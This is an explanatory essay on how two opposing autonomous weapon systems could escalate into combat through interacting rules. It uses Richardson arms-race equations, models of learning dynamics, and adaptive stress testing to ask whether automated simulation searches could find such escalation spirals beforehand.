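# Searching for unstable interactions between two opposing autonomous weapon systems

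## Two automatic forces reacting to each other

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further instruction once a person has switched it on. In a standoff, it may meet another such system whose rules the other side keeps secret, and each system then reacts to the other's actions. Two systems that passed their own tests could start or enlarge a fight without anyone ordering it. Engineers in aviation and road transport already use automated searches in simulation to find rare failures. It is an open question whether such searches could also find dangerous encounters between opposing weapons before they happen.

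In a hypothetical example, two countries, North and South, claim the same stretch of sea and patrol it with armed uncrewed boats. North's boat approaches any unidentified vessel until its camera can make out the hull. If the vessel turns toward it at speed, North's boat points its fire-control radar (the beam that guides weapons) at the vessel. It also returns fire if shot at. South's boat holds its position until another vessel comes within three nautical miles at more than 20 knots, then turns to meet the vessel and speeds up to block its way. It fires at any fire-control radar that illuminates it.

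North's boat approaches at 30 knots to inspect South's boat, which turns and heads toward it at 25 knots. North's software detects a vessel turning toward it at speed and switches on the radar. South's boat responds by firing, and North's fires back. From three miles apart, the boats would need a little over three minutes to reach each other, but the step from radar beam to gunfire can take seconds.

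Each rule is a defensible precaution, so it is hard to say which one was bad. The trouble comes from each side's system mistaking the other's routine or defensive action for something more hostile. The last step has a precedent, with a human pilot in place of one of the systems. In the Iraq War, an American F-16 pilot fired on an American Patriot air-defense battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft, and destroyed the radar. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the incident. The report is by a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

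### What a test of one side leaves out

A system's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does from what it senses. It may be a handful of if-then statements, as with the two boats, or a neural network with millions of parameters. The *system under test* is the one whose failures the tester is looking for, which for North's engineers is North's boat. They do not have South's boat, so to simulate it they must write an *opponent model*, a stand-in that moves and shoots as they suppose South's boat would.

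In symbols, let $s_t$ be the situation at time step $t$: positions, speeds, which radars are on. North's boat takes the action $a_t = \pi_N(o^N_t)$, where $\pi_N$ is its policy and $o^N_t$ is what its sensors pick up of $s_t$. South's boat takes $b_t = \pi_S(o^S_t)$. The two actions together produce the next situation,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, b_t),$$

which both boats sense in their turn. This is a *closed loop*: what North's boat does at one step changes what South's boat senses at the next, and so what South's boat does, and so what North's boat senses after that. If the testers use a target on a fixed course in place of South's boat, $b_t$ becomes a list that somebody wrote in advance. Nothing North's boat does can change it, and the loop is open.

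North's boat could pass a thousand tests of that kind, in which a freighter goes by on a steady course and the boat approaches, photographs the hull and leaves. South's engineers might test their boat against a fast launch that turns away when blocked, and it would pass too. The fight happens only when a vessel that keeps approaching meets a blocking vessel that shoots when illuminated, and neither side has both to test together. A simulation could include an opponent model that reacts, but that model would be a guess at South's actual policy, $\pi_S$.

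Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, makes the same distinction from the strategist's side. The obvious danger is that one side's weapon makes a mistake and the other side's commanders draw the wrong conclusion from it. The less obvious one is a miscalculation that arises between the two sides' systems. Leys also doubts that experience will cure this, because both militaries are under pressure to field the newest system they have, and what they learned from two older systems meeting may not hold for the successors. (The arithmetic is unkind as well. Ten software versions in each fleet make a hundred pairs.)

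The loop in "human in the loop" is the one between a weapon and its operator, not the closed loop between two opposing weapons, though the two affect each other. Scharre distinguishes weapons that stop and wait for a person's approval, weapons that carry on unless a supervisor steps in, and weapons that nobody can supervise or halt in time. A person who approves every shot interrupts the closed loop each time, while a supervisor interrupts it only after noticing a problem, working out what it is, and getting a command through. Navies accept that risk when requiring approval looks more dangerous. Leys notes that crews can set the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships to engage incoming missiles by itself, because waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship. Supervisors may also fail to step in because they trust the system too much. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*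 (Gault, 2026) quotes Laurent Gisel, a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, on the tendency to trust automated systems, which grows when people are tired, stressed or hurried, as soldiers usually are.

Scharre describes three settings for what a weapon does when an enemy jams its radio link. A "fail-safe" craft attacks only targets that people approved beforehand and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A "fail-dangerous" craft may also use limited, proportional lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" craft may attack new targets as they turn up. The fail-dangerous setting may be a reasonable compromise for a single craft. But two boats that have both lost their links and switched to self-defense mode can produce the exchange off North's and South's coast, provided that South's programmers counted a targeting radar as an attack.

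### The flash-war argument

A *flash war* is fighting that starts or grows because automatic systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. Scharre named it after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices down within minutes. In the 2016 report, he argues that competition between militaries rewards speed, which requires automation. Automation quickens the pace of battle, giving the other side a reason to automate further. Rivals do not show each other their algorithms, so nobody can work out beforehand how two of them will interact. The harm from a faulty interaction depends on how dangerous the task is and how long people take to correct the fault, and a fast weapon can do a lot of damage in that time. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but no arbiter can halt a war, so each military has to build its own safeguards. He concludes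 that unexpected interactions, or hacking, could produce a flash war in which "conflicts quickly spiral out of human control".

Scharre presents a flash war as a possibility and doesn't estimate its probability. He also advises officials to distrust their confidence in any estimate of the risk of using an autonomous weapon. Most of his report concerns another danger, a weapon that keeps firing on its own side's forces until it runs out of ammunition. He discusses the flash war near the end, as a question of stability between states.

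Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) applies the argument to armed standoffs short of war, where it is strongest. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan also claims, and Japan sent a fighter to intercept it. Japan then announced that it would shoot down any drone that entered its territory, a harsher rule than the one for crewed aircraft. China replied that it would regard an attack on its drones as an act of war and strike back. These public policies would lead to a fight if both governments followed them. So far people have had to carry them out, and people can hesitate. In the book, Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, describes a scenario without people in that role, in which two autonomous patrols work the same stretch of the border between India and Pakistan. Each has permission to escalate in self-defense and is linked to other systems.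 Roff worries less about any single robot than about those links, because one exchange of fire could draw in a whole network.

How to search for such an event depends on what kind of escalation it is. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) separates accidental escalation, which follows from events that nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts on purpose but does not see that the other will take the act as escalatory. If a drone strays over a border because of a software fault, any escalation that follows is accidental. (In 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone wandered 23 miles off course toward the restricted airspace around Washington, according to *Army of None*.) The encounter between North and South is inadvertent escalation, because both boats worked as designed and both governments meant their rules as caution. Scharre's term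 "flash war" covers both kinds. A tester might find a navigation fault by examining one drone, but inadvertent escalation appears only when the two sides' systems interact.

States sometimes escalate deliberately, taking risks to frighten an opponent, and automation can help them do this. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of autonomous vessels that fire on any foreign craft within a set distance, after the defender has publicly announced that they are switched to automatic. If a hostile captain crosses the line and the vessels fire, the defender has done what it threatened to do, and there is no bug to find. If the captain never heard the warning, or did not believe it, the same shots under the same rule are inadvertent escalation. The simulator would show identical tracks in both cases, so a person has to specify which one the search should count as a failure.

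### Why combat is not traffic

The search methods that might apply here come mostly from aircraft collision avoidance and road traffic. One of them, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure, which for two aircraft means a collision. Road traffic is easier to test because nearly all drivers want to avoid a crash and follow much the same rules. A tester can start building a model of other drivers from published law and recordings of ordinary driving. Other drivers make mistakes, sometimes terrible ones, but they rarely choose the mistake that would do the most harm to the car under test.

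Armed forces have reasons to do the opposite of all this. They classify how their systems work, and Sacks points out that secrecy also makes it harder for an opponent to tell a defensive system from an offensive one. They also use deception. Scharre lists spoofing, or feeding false data to an enemy's sensors, and "behavioral hacking", or exploiting an enemy system's predictable reactions. In Ukraine, the practical question is whether dummy targets can fool AI guidance, which the Ukrainian news site LB.ua discussed in *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). An opponent may also want the other side's machine to fail, preferably in public. Leys notes that because a more adaptable weapon can easily defeat a perfectly predictable one, designers have a motive to make their weapons' policies hard to predict, which also makes them hard for the enemy's testers to model.

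The contrast can be overstated, because two governments in a standoff may be rivals in almost everything and still both want to avoid an accidental war, much as drivers want to avoid an accident. Secrecy also has disadvantages for the side that keeps it. In the most stable version of the blockade that Sacks considers, both sides know where the line is and what happens beyond it. Secrets can also leak or be recovered from a crashed weapon. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators opened the wreck of a Russian drone and found its object-recognition software unencrypted and readable. A tester could use such software in an opponent model, but would learn little from it about how the weapon would respond to a warning or to fire.

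### Weapons in use in 2026

That drone is the best-publicized case of a weapon that picked its own target. It killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, in what experts believe were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, according to a New York Times investigation that Ruberry summarized in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). The evidence comes largely from one party to the war. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and several others and say they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, as Tu.no reported in *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukraine had earlier tried fully autonomous attack drones, but their maker told New Scientist that this was a test that never led to wide use, according to Lrytas's *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026). The day after the New York Times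 story, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross were still warning that such weapons "could soon be used", in the wording of AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Automatic systems come closest to facing each other in air defense. Ukraine has developed a system that automates 95% of the work of intercepting drones, according to OnAlert's *Drones vs AI* (2026), so a largely automatic interceptor could well meet an attacker that steers itself. Public reporting does not settle whether two opposing systems have yet reacted to each other with no person involved on either side. An interception during a war is also a poor guide to a peacetime standoff, because the two sides are already shooting.

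### The question and the answers to it

Before two opposing autonomous weapon systems meet, an automated search in simulation might find the sequences of events in which they would escalate together. The search could vary the opponent's behavior, the weather and the sensor errors. No published study seems to have tried this on two opposing weapon systems, so any judgment about whether it would work must rely on evidence from neighboring fields.

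Optimists reason that policies are software and simulated encounters take few resources to run, so methods that find rare collisions between aircraft should also find rare exchanges of fire. Skeptics reply that the search can explore only the opponents its designers thought to include, while a real adversary hides its policy, revises it, and may build it around weaknesses the tests missed. Others doubt that there is much to find. Bradford Tousley, who directed an office at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Scharre for *Army of None* that ships, aircraft and missiles take time to cross physical space. Even a hypersonic munition needs about 20 minutes to fly 700 miles, which in principle gives people time to intervene. Tousley made an exception for electronic warfare and cyberspace, where a bad exchange can be over in milliseconds.

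## How two sound systems can become unstable together

Simple arithmetic shows how two weapons that are safe alone can be dangerous together, and how small the cause can be.

### The round-trip gain

Suppose that one number measures how active each boat is, taking in its speed of approach, the radars it has on and how close its weapons are to firing. Real boats have no such number, but it is enough to show the mechanism. Every half second, each boat sets its activity to a fixed multiple of its reading of the other's last activity. This multiple is the boat's *gain*. If $x_t$ is North's activity at step $t$ and $y_t$ is South's, then

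$$x_{t+1} = G_N\, m_N\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = G_S\, m_S\, x_t,$$

where $G_N$ and $G_S$ are the gains. The factor $m$ is 1 for a boat that reads the other correctly and 1.2 for a boat that overreads by 20%. Whatever North does comes back to North two steps later, multiplied by the *round-trip gain*,

$$R = G_N\, m_N\, G_S\, m_S.$$

If each boat has a gain of 0.9 and reads the other correctly, it responds slightly less strongly than the other acted. $R$ is then 0.81, and a provocation dies out, shrinking to about an eighth of its size in ten round trips. If each boat instead overestimates the other's activity by 20%, each effective gain rises to 1.08 and $R$ to 1.08 × 1.08 = 1.166. Activity then grows tenfold in 15 round trips, which take 15 seconds. This is an *escalation spiral*, a sequence in which each side's reaction provokes a stronger one from the other.

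Testing either boat alone would miss this instability. If North's engineers test their overreading boat against a simulated opponent that reads correctly, $R$ is 0.97, and the provocation still fades, though slowly. South's engineers get the same result. If only one boat overreads, it must do so by more than 23% to make the loop unstable, but 12% is enough if both do.

### Richardson's arms race

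Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, arrived at the same condition about a century ago, when he was trying to describe the causes of war mathematically. His model of an arms race is a pair of equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the armament levels of two nations, and $dx/dt$ is the rate at which the first nation's level is rising. The term $ky$ is the first nation's reaction to the second's arms, where $k$ is the strength of the reaction per unit. The term $-ax$ represents fatigue and expense, which increase as the first nation's arsenal grows. The constant $g$ is grievance, a push to arm even when the rival has no weapons, and is negative for a contented nation. In the second nation's equation, $l$, $b$ and $h$ correspond to $k$, $a$ and $g$.

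To connect this with the boats, hold $y$ still. The first nation stops changing when $x = (ky + g)/a$, so one more unit of $y$ ends up adding $k/a$ units to $x$. That ratio is the nation's gain. The other nation's is $l/b$, and the round-trip gain is $kl/ab$, which is below 1 exactly when $ab > kl$. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, derives the condition formally. The distance from equilibrium changes as $e^{\lambda t}$, where

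$$\lambda^2 + (a+b)\lambda + (ab - kl) = 0.$$

Both solutions for $\lambda$ are real. If $ab > kl$, both are negative and the nations return to equilibrium. If $kl > ab$, one is positive and any small departure from equilibrium grows.

Grievances move the equilibrium but do not affect whether it is stable, so two nations with no aggressive intent can still race if they react strongly enough to each other's arms. Whether they do depends on where they start. An unstable equilibrium of this kind lies on a dividing line, called a *separatrix*, above which armaments climb without limit and below which they fall. A tester may therefore see the same two policies escalate without limit from one starting position but not from another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recounts that Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito asked in 1984 when a build-up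 would carry two sides across such a threshold.

Richardson tested his equations on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defense budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The part above about £195 million roughly doubled every year, as the model predicts for an unstable pair. The fit is close, but to only four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, or from both countries reacting to a third. Smith reports that most surveys of later attempts found only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most cases between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship then seems to have broken down, at about the time both became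 nuclear powers.

Smith also quotes Richardson's description of the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Assuming that nobody stops to think is a serious weakness in a theory of governments, but much less of one in a theory of software, because a boat with a fixed policy responds the same way to the same reading until somebody updates it. The model may therefore suit two machines better than it suited the nations Richardson had in mind, although this is inferred from how such software works and no one has measured it.

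Smith notes that three nations can be unstable together even when every pair among them is stable. The same can happen with boats that each have a gain of 0.6. Two of these boats have a round-trip gain of 0.36, so any disturbance dies out within seconds. But if three boats each respond to the summed activity of the other two, activity grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step. Testing every pair would not reveal this instability.

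### What the linear model leaves out

In Richardson's equations, half the provocation produces half the response, but a boat's rules contain *thresholds*, levels at which it does something new, such as firing a missile. The gain at a threshold has no fixed value, because a small change in the other boat's behavior produces gunfire if it crosses the threshold and nothing if it doesn't. Thresholds can calm an encounter, since a boat that ignores everything below a certain level will not amplify small disturbances. They can also lead to shooting in a stable loop. Suppose that both boats have gains of 0.9, read each other correctly, and add one unit of activity at each step out of standing suspicion (Richardson's grievance). The round-trip gain is 0.81, so the system is stable under the linear condition, and both boats would settle at an activity of 10. If either one fires when the other reaches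 8, the shooting starts after eight seconds.

When systems have several thresholds, each response can trigger the next. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders tighten their defense policies to look tough in negotiations and code the new limits directly into their drones. One boundary violation then sets off an automatic response that crosses a deeper boundary, and this repeats until there is a general war. The scenario is fictional and has no assigned probability, but it escalates in the same way as the two boats, whose rules led from approach to blocking to radar to gunfire. The steps before gunfire can be reversed, since a boat can switch off its radar or turn away and the loop can then wind down, but a shell cannot be recalled once fired.

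Delay is another omission. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied a version in which each side acts on information that is $\tau$ old, both about its rival's arms and about its own. They proved that even when $ab > kl$, the balance is stable only if the delay stays below a critical value. For two identical sides their formula reduces to

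$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2(a+k)}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $k = 0.9$ per second, the limit is 0.83 seconds. If the delay is longer, the two sides overshoot. North increases its activity in response to a surge that South has already ended, South reacts to that increase, and the swings widen, with one side up while the other is down. Any of the peaks may cross a firing threshold. Faria and Martynyuk also found that an earlier limit, published by Hill, was three times too high. The result depends on each side being slow to register its own activity. If only information about the opponent arrived late, no delay could destabilize a pair with $ab > kl$.

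This seems to contradict the flash-war argument, in which the danger comes from speed. Wilmes and van Waas (2024), in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, have evidence on the side of speed. They simulated two nations buying autonomous weapons over 30 years, and races were more common when the nations reacted quickly to each other. But the formula can accommodate both. The coefficients $a$ and $k$ measure how hard a side reacts per second, while $\tau$ measures how old its information is. Doubling the coefficients halves the delay that the pair can tolerate, so the worst combination is a strong, rapid response to stale data. A boat with a fast processor and a slow classifier would have exactly that. (Wilmes and van Waas modeled procurement and left fighting out altogether, so their result supports the general point and says little about boats.)

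Military alert levels also tend to rise more easily than they fall, and this *ratchet* can turn harmless errors into a spiral. Suppose both boats overread by 20% at one step and underread by 20% at the next, so that the errors average zero. With gains of 0.9, activity is multiplied by 1.08 and then by 0.72, and the disturbance soon disappears. But if a rule prevents either boat from lowering its activity by more than 5% per step, it limits the effect of the underreadings and leaves the overreadings unchanged. The factors become 1.08 and 0.95, whose product is 1.026, and activity grows tenfold in about a minute and a half. *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race* adds a gentler form of memory to Richardson's model by making grievance follow the rival's arms with a lag. When the lag is long, old provocations still influence a nation well after its rival has disarmed.

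Finally, the linear model gives neither side a reason to shoot first. Real weapons may have one, because a boat that waits can lose its missiles before it uses them. Suppose North's programmers put the cost of a needless fight at $C$ and the cost of losing the boat with its weapons unfired at $L$. If $p$ is the probability that South is about to attack, firing first looks better once

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

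When a needless fight is nine times as bad as losing the boat, North should fire only if an attack is more than 90% likely. When the boat carries enough of the fleet's missiles to make the two outcomes equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%. South's programmers can do the same calculation. If they suspect that North's threshold is low, they have more reason to expect an attack. That brings South closer to its own threshold, which gives North more reason to expect an attack too. Each side's estimate of the chance of attack can rise this way while both boats stay still, and a log of speeds and radar emissions would not show it.

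### Mutual misreading

The 20% error in the boats' arithmetic stands for a mistake in interpretation, which is more complicated than a badly calibrated sensor. North's camera and radar may measure South's course and speed perfectly while its software misinterprets them. This *mutual misreading* of precautions as hostility involves two errors on each side. North's software, for example, misjudges what South is doing by classing a blocking maneuver as the start of an attack. It also doesn't represent the fact that South sees a boat approaching at 30 knots as a threat. North's policy therefore treats South's turn as independent of North's actions, although North's approach caused it.

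Richardson noticed this in governments. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quotes his suspicion that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was only defensiveness. In the equations, an observer mistakes $k$, a reaction to the observer's own behavior, for $g$, a standing hostility.

The two errors can reinforce each other even when both sensors report correct numbers. Suppose South overreads North by 20% and so responds at 1.08 times North's activity. If North's designers assumed that South reads North accurately, they expected a response of 0.9 times, so South appears 20% more active to North's software than a defensive boat should be. A policy that scores hostility by unexplained activity would then raise North's reading of South by about 20%. South's misreading has caused North's, and the loop, which was just stable with one error, is unstable with two.

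Misreading also removes a safeguard in one of Richardson's variants. In that variant, each nation reacts with strength $K$ to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, rather than to the rival's level, and the model never runs away. Richardson judged the variant inadequate because arms races do occur. But if two identical nations each overestimate the other's arms by 20%, each aims at 1.2 times its rival's true level, and the pair is stable only if fatigue $a > 0.2K$. Nations that react quickly and have little fatigue will therefore race, each believing that it is only catching up. The nations in Wilmes and van Waas's simulation under- or overestimated each other by around 25%, and a larger bias increased their urgency to build.

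### Opponents that learn

So far both policies have stayed fixed. If each side also adjusts its policy after seeing how the last encounters went, the pair may never settle into a pattern that a tester could learn. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed this in rock-paper-scissors. Two simulated players used reinforcement learning, playing moves more often when they had paid off. If $x_i$ is how often the first player chooses move $i$, it changes as

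$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(Ay)_i - xAy\right],$$

where $(Ay)_i$ is that move's average payoff against the second player's current habits $y$, and $xAy$ is the first player's average payoff over all moves. A move that does better than average becomes more frequent. Game theory's solution, the Nash equilibrium, is for both to play each move a third of the time, after which neither can gain by changing.

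The learners never got there. The experimenters varied the payoff for a tie by giving one player a small amount $\varepsilon$ and taking the same amount from the other, so one's gain was always the other's loss. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the players' habits followed regular, repeating patterns. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ three of the five starting points listed in the paper led to *chaos*, meaning that tiny differences at the start grew exponentially, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ four of them did. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could tell beforehand which one a start would produce. When the payoffs no longer summed to zero, the players cycled from rock to paper to scissors and stayed near each move longer on every circuit. If the tie payoffs added up to more than zero, the length of the stays varied irregularly.

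Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked how common such behavior is. They generated games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. Each move $i$ had a score $Q_i$, which the player updated by

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \text{average payoff of } i,$$

and moves with higher scores became more probable. A large $\alpha$ means a short memory. Play tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. It tended toward chaos when the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. (That Sato and colleagues found chaos in a zero-sum game fits this, since their players forgot nothing.) In the chaotic cases, payoffs went through long calm stretches broken by bursts of violent change. With more players the outlook is poorer still: Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics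 in games with many players*, found that the range of conditions under which play settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

These results apply to weapons only at one remove. Strategies in both of the two-player models change slowly, over a great many rounds, so the chaos would appear over months of patrols and software updates and not within a firefight. A boat whose software stays frozen while it is at sea is not learning at all. Two navies that retrain their boats after every season of encounters are learning, however, and they keep their logs, which gives them long memories. They are not playing a zero-sum game either, because both lose from an accidental war. Galla and Farmer did not look at games in which the players' interests mostly coincide, so their map does not say where such a standoff would fall. Nor is chaos the same as escalation, since learners can wander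 unpredictably among harmless habits. What it would undermine is the inference from a quiet record to a stable pair. If calm stretches and bursts come from the same process, five peaceful years between the two fleets are weak evidence about the sixth. (Combat simulators can be chaotic even when every rule in them is fixed, but that may be a fault of the simulator.)

### Recognizing a runaway engagement in a log

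An automated search needs a rule that a program can apply to the record of a simulated encounter. A rule based only on high activity would also count one-sided surges, which may be worth knowing about but are not spirals. Wilmes and van Waas counted a run as an arms race if either nation's defense spending rose by more than 50% in five years, and in about a fifth of the races they found, only one of the two nations had exceeded that threshold.

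For the two boats, a tester could rank the possible acts on a ladder: patrolling, approaching, blocking, switching on fire-control radar, firing. An encounter would then count as a *runaway engagement* if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It opens with an act that the acting side's own rules treat as routine or defensive.
2. At least three responses follow in alternation, each on a higher rung than the act it answers.
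3. Each response depends on the act before it. When the tester restarts the simulation just before that act, keeps the same random numbers and substitutes ordinary patrolling, the response disappears.
4. The sequence reaches a line that people drew in advance, such as one side firing on the other.
5. It gets from the first response to that line in less time than a supervisor needs to notice and intervene.

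North and South's encounter passes the first four tests. Each of the three responses to North's approach escalates the encounter, and the third is gunfire. North's radar turns on only if South's boat moves, and South's guns fire only if the radar is on. Whether the encounter passes the last test depends on how much time the supervisors need.

The reruns take the most resources, but they address the problem Smith raised about the years before 1914, when budgets on both sides could have risen for separate reasons. Historians cannot rerun 1909 with a smaller German budget, whereas testers can make the equivalent change in a simulator and rerun it as often as they like.

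Where the log records a measured quantity, such as closing speed, the tester can also estimate the round-trip gain directly by comparing a boat's activity before and after both sides have reacted. The ladder only ranks actions by severity, so dividing one rung number by another would be meaningless. With rungs, the tester can only count how many the two sides climbed and how fast. Encounters that meet every condition except the time limit are still escalation spirals, and the tester should count them separately, because a supervisor who could have stopped them might not have. The tester must set the time limit before the runs begin, since choosing it afterward would make it possible to get almost any number of runaway engagements.

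## How automated failure search works

Once a tester has a rule for recognizing a runaway engagement, a program can apply it to any number of simulated encounters, but choosing which encounters to simulate is hard. In five minutes North's boat makes 600 half-second decisions, and before each one the swell, the camera's errors and South's next move can each vary in several ways, so nobody could run every combination. If the program picks encounters at random, with everything as likely as it would be at sea, it uses almost all the computing time on boats that pass each other without incident. Engineers can prove mathematically that some small systems never fail, but this is impractical for large ones. An automated search uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next, without attempting such a proof.

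### Three different tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks for such a search. Let $x$ list the *disturbances* at each step of a run, meaning everything that varies, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors and the moves of other vehicles. The simulator turns $x$ into a history $f(x)$, which either meets the safety requirement $\psi$ or violates it. A *disturbance model* assigns a probability $p(x)$ to each list.

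- *Falsification* looks for any failure at all, meaning some $x$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failure with the highest probability, $\arg\max_x p(x)$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$.
- *Failure probability estimation* computes the chance that a run fails, $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$, where the bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

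The answers can differ greatly. Suppose that one sequence of events leading to gunfire has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that 5,000 other sequences have a probability of one in a million each. Falsification may return any of the 5,001 sequences. Most-likely failure analysis returns the 1-in-10,000 sequence. The total probability of failure is 0.0001 + 0.005 = 0.0051, so the most likely failure accounts for only about 2% of it.

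Falsification doesn't need probabilities, so it is useful when nobody knows how likely South is to take any given action. But it may return an implausible failure, because a sufficiently hostile environment can make almost any system fail. In a test of a self-driving car, for example, the search could make an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment.

All three tasks go faster if the search can tell a near miss from an uneventful run. For collisions, the usual measure is the *miss distance*, the closest that two vehicles came to each other. Escalation has no such natural measure. A tester could count how many rungs of the escalation ladder an encounter climbed, but that count is a much coarser guide than a distance.

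### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* performs most-likely failure analysis. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start from the objective

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $x_t$ is the disturbance at that step, and $E$ is the set of situations that count as failures. The probabilities multiply because the model treats the disturbance at each step as independent of earlier ones, given the situation.

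A learning algorithm cannot easily work with this directly, since it gets no guidance until a run happens to end in $E$. Lee and colleagues therefore turn the objective into a reward that the algorithm collects along the way. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger product always has a larger logarithm, so the best sequence stays the same if each step earns $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$. The requirement to end in failure becomes a payment at the end:

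$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every step before the end,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, trying disturbances and returning to those that led to a high total. In effect it plays the environment against the system under test, and pays for every unlikely move.

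Here are three invented encounters of ten steps each, with a bonus of 100 and with none:

| Encounter | Probability of each step | Sum of logs | Ending | Total, $R_E = 100$ | Total, $R_E = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine of 0.5, one of 0.001 | −13.1 | gunfire | 86.9 | −13.1 |
| B | ten of 0.2 | −16.1 | gunfire | 83.9 | −16.1 |
| C | ten of 0.5 | −6.9 | boats pass, $d = 3$ | −9.9 | −9.9 |

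With the bonus, the search ranks A, in which one very unlikely sensor error starts the fight, above B, in which ten mildly unusual things happen in a row, because A is 19 times as likely as B. Without the bonus, the search ranks the peaceful encounter C highest, because avoiding improbable events earns more reward than finding a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gets the same effect by giving zero reward for a failure and imposing a large penalty, 10,000 in one example, on a run that ends without one.

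The reward does not depend on how severe a failure is. Once the search has found a failure, it optimizes only the probability of the path leading to it. A tester who cares more about a fleet battle than about a single burst of gunfire has to build that preference into the definition of $E$.

Many simulators give no access to $s_t$. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave Lee and colleagues its collision-avoidance software as a compiled file whose memory they could not inspect, so they controlled the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates these from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At each step, the search picks a seed instead of a gust of wind, and the list of seeds so far represents the hidden situation. To return to a situation, the program restarts the simulation and replays the list.

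The search builds a tree of such lists, in a procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each run goes as follows:

1. At a point that earlier runs have visited $N$ times, the program adds a new random seed if it has tried fewer than $kN^{\alpha}$ seeds there. With the settings in the aircraft study, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.
2. It then takes the seed with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$. $Q$ is the average total reward that followed this seed, and $n$ is how often the program has used it. The second term favors seeds with few trials, and $c$ sets how strongly.
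3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and finishes the run with random seeds.
4. It updates $Q$ for every seed it chose from the tree and saves the run if it is the best so far.

The result is a list of seeds that anyone with the simulator can replay. Seed 41 has no more in common with seed 42 than with any other seed, so the search can't improve a promising run by changing its seed slightly. The method also needs a runnable copy of the software, although a sealed system from a contractor would be enough.

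### Two aircraft carrying the same system

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which the FAA was developing to replace the collision-avoidance system TCAS. The prototypes predate the final version, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Like TCAS, ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. In each encounter, both aircraft carried the same prototype. Advice to one pilot changed that aircraft's path, which the other aircraft's system was tracking, so the two systems formed a closed loop.

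The simulated sensors had no noise. Pilots obeyed perfectly, five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one. The search could vary only how the pilots flew when they were not following advice, and it drew those movements from a statistical model built from radar records of American airspace. A failure was a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The experimenters chose 100 starting positions that were likely to lead to a failure and ran 2,000 iterations of the search on each.

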